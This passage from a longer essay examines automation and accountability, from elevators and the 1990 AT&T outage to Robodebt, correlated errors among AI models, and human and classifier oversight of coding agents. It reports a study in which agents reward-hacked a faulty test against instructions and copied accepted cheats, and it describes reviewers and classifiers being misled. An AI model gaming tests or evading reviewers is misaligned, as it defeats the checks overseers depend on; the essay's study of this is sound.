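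Laws and inspections can make a building's owner answerable for an elevator that has no operator, but passengers cannot see this happening. Perhaps that is why some people still want an attendant. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that people protested when New York's transport authority announced it would reassign two dozen elevator operators from five of its deepest subway stations.

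### Driverless taxis and customer service

Driverless taxis resemble the elevators of 1954, but with much better safety figures. In an American Automobile Association survey published in February 2025, 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and 61 per cent said they would be afraid to. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's taxis, with no one at the wheel, had about 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but they compared actual crashes, which Lerch never did.

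The survey covered drivers in general, most of whom had presumably never ridden in such a taxi. Waymo's taxis have much the same equipment as was used in the 1950s, including recorded announcements, a button to make the car pull over and a way to talk to a support agent.

When Tesla began carrying passengers in its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. A tenant in 1954 could reasonably assume that the operator of an automatic elevator was there for reassurance, but Tesla's passengers could not tell whether the employee was there to reassure them or because he might have to intervene.

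Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 64 per cent would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that AI would make it harder to reach a person.

Experiments can separate attitudes like these from how well the machine performs. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a finance company. A chatbot that did not disclose that it was a machine sold as much as proficient staff. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent, even though the product and sales script were the same. Customers thought the chatbot knew less and cared less when it identified itself.

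However, people do not always prefer to deal with a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI system over a human recruiter. Interviews by the AI system led to 12 per cent more job offers. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so a person remained answerable for the result even when the AI system conducted the interview.

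Some companies have brought staff back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company was hiring again so customers could always reach a person. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the staff's union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer them.

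Both cases are quite different from the elevators. By the companies' own accounts, the service had fallen short in one case, and in the other the bank had misjudged how much work was left. Customers who wanted a person may have been right about these systems, as Dill was about the dial.

European law gives people the right to deal with a person in some cases. Under the EU's data protection regulation, someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. A directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from June 2026, lets customers who are dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before they sign a contract. Such rights can restore the answerability that a recording lacks, but only if the person who responds can change the outcome and not just repeat the chatbot's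 answer.

### Reassurance that a machine has not earned

Features that calm people can also make them rely on an unreliable machine. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some rode in a car that steered itself, and others in one that drove the same way but also had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted Iris more. Otis similarly suggested that building owners use the voice of a movie actress.

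People can trust a machine too much even after seeing it fail. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. Half of them had watched the same robot make mistakes while guiding them a few minutes earlier.

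A company can reduce the risk by choosing features that would still help if the machine were bad. A stop button is most useful in a dangerous car, and a telephone line to an engineer helps people get out of a broken elevator. A pleasant voice soothes passengers whether the elevator is good or bad. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine lets them use what they have learned about its mistakes. A company that wanted only their trust would leave this out, because it may make them less willing to buy, as Luo and colleagues found.

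## Many separate people replaced by one program

Every copy of a machine tends to make the same mistakes, which lets customers learn what they are but is also a danger. When one telephone operator misheard a number, the woman at the next position was handling a different call and usually heard hers correctly. If one program does the work of a thousand operators, a fault in it is present at every position.

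A *correlated error* is a mistake that several checkers make on the same case for the same reason. The cause may be a line of code, a misprinted directory or a bad instruction, so people make correlated errors too, though seldom a thousand at a time.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose 1,000 operators each connect one call a day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misdirecting it. About ten calls a day will be misdirected, and very rarely more than twenty. Now suppose one program connects all 1,000 calls and has a 1 per cent chance each day of a fault that misdirects every one of them. The average is still ten a day, but the program makes no mistakes on most days and, on about one day in a hundred, misdirects all 1,000 calls, including any calls for help.

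Correlation also matters when one checker's job is to catch what another misses. Let each of two checkers miss a share *p* of errors, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, the misses are unrelated, and if it is 1, both checkers always miss the same errors. The share that gets past both is

*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

Independent checkers would both miss *p*², and the rest of the formula is the extra cost of their shared causes.

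| Correlation *r* | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, a firm that assumes their misses are independent would expect the second to catch nine in ten of the errors the first missed. With *r* at 0.5, the second catches fewer than half of them. The proportional effect is larger for more accurate checkers: raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the errors that get past both by 5.5 if each misses 10 per cent, and by about 50 if each misses 1 per cent.

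### The AT&T failure of 15 January 1990

In mid-December 1989, AT&T loaded the same new software into all 114 large switches in its long-distance network, according to an AT&T director quoted in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). The update was meant to help the switches reach a backup signalling network faster if the main one had problems, but it contained a flaw that had no noticeable effect for a month.

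Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, reproduced the company's official account of what happened on the afternoon of Monday 15 January:

1. At about 2.30 p.m. a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and automatic messages told the connecting switches to send it no calls. This was routine.
2. The New York switch recovered and began sending out calls again. When a neighbouring switch received the first one, its processor started updating its record to show that New York was back in service.
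3. The flaw left that processor vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two more calls arrived from New York within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged some of its data, and the processor went out of service to restart.
4. Each processor had a twin, which took over. Another closely spaced pair of calls then knocked out the twin, and the neighbouring switch lost its connection to the signalling network.
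5. Processors in other switches went out of service in the same way, and the trouble spread through the network. The steady flow of new calls kept setting it off again.

*All Circuits are Busy Now*, another account of the collapse, adds that when a disabled switch recovered, it began sending out its backlog of calls, which shut down other switches. The paper traces the flaw to a single "break" command in a program written in C. The command makes the computer leave a block of instructions early, and here the computer apparently left a larger block than the programmer intended.

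The twin processors were a sensible precaution against worn-out parts, because two parts rarely fail within seconds of each other. But both processors ran the same program and received the same traffic, so for this fault *r* was close to 1. The trouble started on a public holiday, when people made fewer calls than on a normal Monday, so heavy traffic was not the cause.

AT&T's engineers tried their standard remedies without success. They then stabilised the network by suspending signalling on the backup links, which reduced the messages reaching the processors, and cleared the last link at 11.30 p.m. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported for The New York Times that customers dialled 148 million calls that day and AT&T completed about 83 million. That leaves about 65 million uncompleted, whereas *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports more than 50 million blocked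 calls. Some calls fail on any day, which may explain the difference.

Customers could still use a rival company by dialling an access code. AT&T's operators refused to tell them this until the company instructed them to give the codes to residential customers who asked. The operators were separate people, but they were presumably all following the same policy, so their refusals were correlated too. A federal regulator said that one reason for encouraging competition was to give callers an alternative in such a case.

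### How manual exchanges failed

One misplaced command could not have brought down a network of operators, but operators could also fail together. After an accident or a fire, many people called at once, as they did in Bryant Pond whenever the siren sounded. An operator who could connect 230 calls an hour could not suddenly connect 500. Operators, unlike automatic switches, also went on strike, which was worse. In April 1919 thousands of operators in New England stopped work and shut down most of the region's telephone service for several days.

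Operators' everyday mistakes may also have spoiled more calls in total than a single large failure. The Bell System carried at least 8.5 billion calls in March 1966. If operators had connected all of them and got one in a hundred wrong, they would have spoiled 85 million calls that month, more than AT&T lost in January 1990. The 1 per cent error rate is hypothetical, but the example shows why a system's worst day is a poor measure of its overall accuracy.

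The two kinds of failure affect callers differently, however. A caller an operator had connected to the wrong house could ask again a minute later and probably get through. In 1990 many callers redialled for hours, and their second attempt was likely to fail for the same reason as their first.

### Robodebt

A program can also apply one wrong assumption to hundreds of thousands of people while working exactly as designed. Australia's Department of Human Services did this with Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

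Welfare benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight. For years the department had compared the income people declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person to check for a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department would demand money back only after these checks.

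Robodebt removed the officer from most of these steps. The software compared the figures, and anyone with a discrepancy received a letter with instructions to explain it online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. While on benefits, she correctly declared that she was earning nothing. Averaging her A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. The software therefore counts A$500 a fortnight as undeclared income for the months when she had no work, and calculates a debt.

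Officers had used averaging before, but rarely, and often after the person had agreed that the result matched their actual pay. The department had evidence that averaging was unreliable without such confirmation. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In the 2015 pilots, about 60 per cent of people did not respond to the department, so it could expect to use averaging in most cases.

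The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years it examined. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files officers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

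The error did not depend on software. In 2015, before the online system was ready, the department ran a manual version in which staff used averaging far more than they had previously. People who all follow the same bad rule also make correlated errors. But the staff could see that the rule was wrong, and some of them objected.

### The staff who noticed

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, raised the problem with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016. She wrote that officers were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, told staff that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials met Taylor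 and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

In January 2017, another employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments for the journalist less than fifteen minutes after hearing of the allegations, and his comments did not address incorrect debts. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the inquiry's finding that a media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect, even though the department recognised the need to add a manual check.

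*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes some of the anonymous accounts that other staff gave the inquiry. One former employee recalled that managers told staff to "shut up and just do our job". Another said the department had dismissed them for speaking out. Nobody has tested these accounts in public, and the inquiry warned against assuming that all staff had the same experience.

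These officers met three of the conditions for an informal check, since they handled cases, could see the mistake and had not been assigned to audit the scheme. But they had no power to do anything about it. The London ambulance allocators could at least override bad suggestions until managers took away their paper forms. The officers' superiors could ignore their objections because the software produced the debts without the officers' agreement. The public therefore lost the protection that officials are often said to provide by objecting to orders.

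Formal oversight also failed, partly because one check relied on another. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials gave him a false explanation of that advice. He relied heavily on the Department of Social Services' assurance that the scheme was lawful, and reported that its rules met the legal requirements. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

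The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people involved. It found that Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman and Withnell by intentionally misleading officials of another department who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. The Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

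### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A firm that uses one AI model to review another's code or invoice decisions needs to know how strongly the two models' errors correlate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two collections of test results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time.

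Two related models from Meta agreed on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one was apparently built from the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Both were wrong on about 22 per cent of all the questions, whereas independent models with that error rate would both be wrong on only about 5 per cent. Using either model to check the other would have caught almost none of its errors.

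These pairs are striking examples, not averages. Across the whole collection, two models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models shared characteristics or were both accurate. A similar pattern appeared among 20 models that scored résumés.

Better models may therefore improve a pair of checkers less than expected from their individual scores. Suppose two models each miss 10 per cent of errors and *r* is 0.25, so 3.25 per cent of errors get past both. That figure is still 3.1 per cent if their successors each miss only 5 per cent but *r* rises to 0.6.

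A model may also be too lenient towards answers like its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied language models as judges of other models' answers and compared the scores each judge gave with how similar the judged model was to the judge. The similarity measure adjusts for the agreement expected when two models are both accurate. More similar models received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84.

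Part of the link between similarity and scores could reflect quality, because a weak model is likely both to differ from a strong judge and to deserve a lower score. But the link remained significant for every judge after controlling for accuracy. It was stronger for small models.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors all correlate by *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. If *r* is 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A paper cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has a similar result in its title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

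Buying the second model from another company does not guarantee independence, as the Google and Writer models show. A firm can measure the correlation between two checkers' misses by planting known errors. If it plants 200 errors and each checker misses 20, independent checkers would have about two misses in common. If they have eleven in common, *r* is 0.5. The same test works for two people, or for a person and a model, and people who trained together may be less independent than their employer expects.

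### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also become alike by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. At least four in five of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. *Reward hacking* means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

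Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Some agents cheated instead, for example by writing code that checked for the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

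Agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's previous code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. A further experiment traced this largely to one sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

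Labelling the cheat as unacceptable helped, but not enough. The table gives results from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
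| An accepted cheat, plus an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed code also cheated. A likely reason is that the record still included the rejected code, which was a working example of how to pass the faulty test that every honest solution had failed. A manager who catches a clerk making a false expense claim does not usually show that claim to the other clerks.

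Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. Where honest agents posted warnings, only 12 per cent were cheating by the end. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

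Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models rank may depend on the version and the task.

All the problems involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. There were no human teams for comparison, and people also copy colleagues who get away with breaking rules. The experiments do show that testing one agent alone can badly underestimate how often a team of its copies will cheat. An agent that cheated 7 per cent of the time by itself cheated much more often when it could read a colleague's accepted cheat.

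### One correction for every copy

A defender of uniform systems can reply that they are easier to fix, because one correction reaches every copy. AT&T's recovery supports this. The day after the failure, engineers restored the previous program on the switches. They then found the flaw, reproduced it in a laboratory and corrected it. If a thousand operators had shared a bad habit, the company would have had to retrain each of them, and later their replacements.

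Past mistakes are also easier to find when they all come from one rule. Once the Australian government stopped averaging incomes, it could look for the debts that relied on averaging and refund them. If thousands of officers had each misjudged cases in their own way, someone would have had to reopen every file.

Outsiders can examine a single rule on behalf of everyone it affects. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider making agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them. It also recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff when an agency designs a new programme. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran the scheme.

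However, a company that can correct every copy at once can also put the same flaw in all of them, as AT&T did with its December update. If AT&T had updated only half of its switches at first, it probably still would not have found the flaw, which went unnoticed for a month in all 114. But the flaw could not have disabled the other half, which would still have been running the old program. AT&T would have had to maintain two versions and wait longer for any benefits of the new one.

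Someone also has to notice the fault and want to fix it. Comparing identical copies of a program doesn't reveal the fault, because they all give the same answer. The 2014 analysis could expose the errors of averaging only because staff had calculated the same debts by hand. AT&T knew within minutes that something was wrong, and the failure was costing it money and customers. The Australian government, by contrast, was counting on the debts for its budget savings, and it kept using averaging for about five years after its lawyers first raised doubts.

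When agents learn from each other's work, even a correction that reaches all of them may not be enough. In Vaid's experiment, every agent could read the audit notice, which came directly after the cheat in the record, and two-thirds still copied the cheat. Deleting the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid leaves that for future research. A company would also have to find any later work that agents had based on the cheat.

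## People kept on to monitor the automation

When an organisation replaces a chain of workers with software, it often keeps one person to watch for the software's mistakes. In the firm whose AI agent matches invoices to orders, that person is the manager who approves large payments. She has to notice the occasional wrong payment among hundreds of correct ones. Psychologists who studied people in factories and aircraft knew decades ago that they are bad at this kind of task.

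### Why watching is harder than doing

When a computer controls an industrial plant, the designers usually leave an operator to watch the computer and take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

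Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice. Someone who runs a plant by hand learns to make a few well-timed adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or the correction. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a monitor who has to respond to an alarm has no time to do this.

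Designers also tend to automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore get little practice on easy cases and take over only when something unusual is happening, when they need more skill than average. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have the least practice.

Her final difficulty has no obvious solution. A company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. He cannot repeat the computer's reasoning in time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

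### What an approver sees

An A operator at a switchboard checked calls as part of connecting them. She noticed a muddled request because it interrupted her work, and the constant flow of calls kept her in practice. But she noticed only what the work required her to attend to. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators, who spot odd changes in the readings they use but may miss changes in other readings.

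Someone who approves an AI agent's actions sees a request that the agent has already prepared. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a coding agent may ask to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run.

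*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web while a person watches, corrects it and approves important steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

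In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Together, they and the agent failed in one of nine attempts to order the right pizza, five of ten to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

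In the second study, people used different summaries to judge answers the agent had already produced. They spotted 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so this comparison is rough, and the participants' explanations are more useful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps and still make a mistake in one of them.

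The researchers then built the list into a new display and tested it on twelve new people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the rest.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
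| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. People missed as many errors with the new display as with the old one, but were more confident when they did. One likely reason is that the display repeated the agent's account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. A modest improvement could easily go undetected in a study of twelve people, but it is a bad sign when people using a safeguard are more confident in their wrong answers.

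### How people respond to agents' requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude proposed a whole plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

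A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because it does not show whether they reject the right requests. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97. An automatic reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

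Many people turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions.

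Anthropic interprets the numbers to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users made 17 per cent of them because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because they already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some of them may have been more trusting from the start.

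Some of this work lasts longer than the half-hour that Bainbridge thought a person could pay attention. Most turns take less than a minute, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

### When software answers the prompt

Anthropic now relies much less on asking users to approve actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have by default used a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action.

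Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without a check. Riskier actions go to a classifier, which applies a fast filter and then reasons more slowly about anything the filter flags. Anthropic lets the classifier see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

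Anthropic justified the change with an experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

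Having a person check the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about sixteen.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and the testers had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The classifier also did less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted inside the company. In those cases it usually recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as a request to clean something up, as permission. Anthropic accepted that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed each action, and it still recommends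 that people review important changes to live systems.

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have interrupted a user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

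The reviewer also refused 90 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. But testers misled it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Much like Bainbridge's plant operator, the person who receives the three remaining requests has not followed the other 9,997 actions but must decide the cases the software could not settle.

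People catch far more under some other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second group had a model review the actions for them. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

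The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, while the people who judged each action blocked about 60 per cent. The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, which postponed the decision. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in the group with rules.

Several differences probably explain why the figure was 60 per cent in Yan's experiment and 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's. More than a third of Yan's actions were improper, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also described what each action would do, and eighteen decisions are too few to tire most people. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it is not clear which mattered most. Both results fit Bainbridge's claim that people are worst at noticing rare events.

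### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the more people rely on an agent, the less able they become to supervise it.

They argue that the person supervising an agent is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user begins to approve them out of habit. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at judging it. The developer may then treat each approval as evidence of success and train the next version on it. That version learns to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

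Mitchell and colleagues describe the last step as a potential loop and don't report a case where it has happened. Much of their evidence for the earlier steps comes from activities other than supervising agents. For example, they cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also rely on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. These findings are reasons for concern, but none of them measures how well someone supervises an agent after a year of doing it.

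They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people could never learn to do it. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and answer that explanations can be wrong and that users rarely study them. The finding that twelve people grew more confident without missing fewer errors supports this answer.

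Tiredness is different from *deskilling*, the loss of a person's ability to do or judge a task that a machine now does. Anthropic's testers got worse within one session, and a break might have restored their attention, but a lost skill takes much longer to rebuild.

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

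A fall of six percentage points is large for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of the fall, and three months is too short to show whether it would last. Doctors generally find more adenomas with AI on, so patients may still benefit overall if AI is always available, though the loss matters most when the AI is off or makes a mistake.

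The evidence about programmers is weaker. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the skills they needed to criticise Claude's code, while others said they were learning faster and working in areas they would have avoided before. Interviews cannot show which effect is larger.

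Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift. They also suggest asking reviewers to write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, limiting how long reviewers work without a break, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing computer failures would destroy the operator's trust in the system. A firm could reduce this risk by planting few errors and revealing each one afterwards. The firm would still be monitoring its employees, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

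### Where the next reviewers will come from

Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Later operators would lack that experience. Something similar may have happened on the telephone network. The operators who stayed after conversion to dial were older on average and had presumably learned on routine calls before handling difficult ones.

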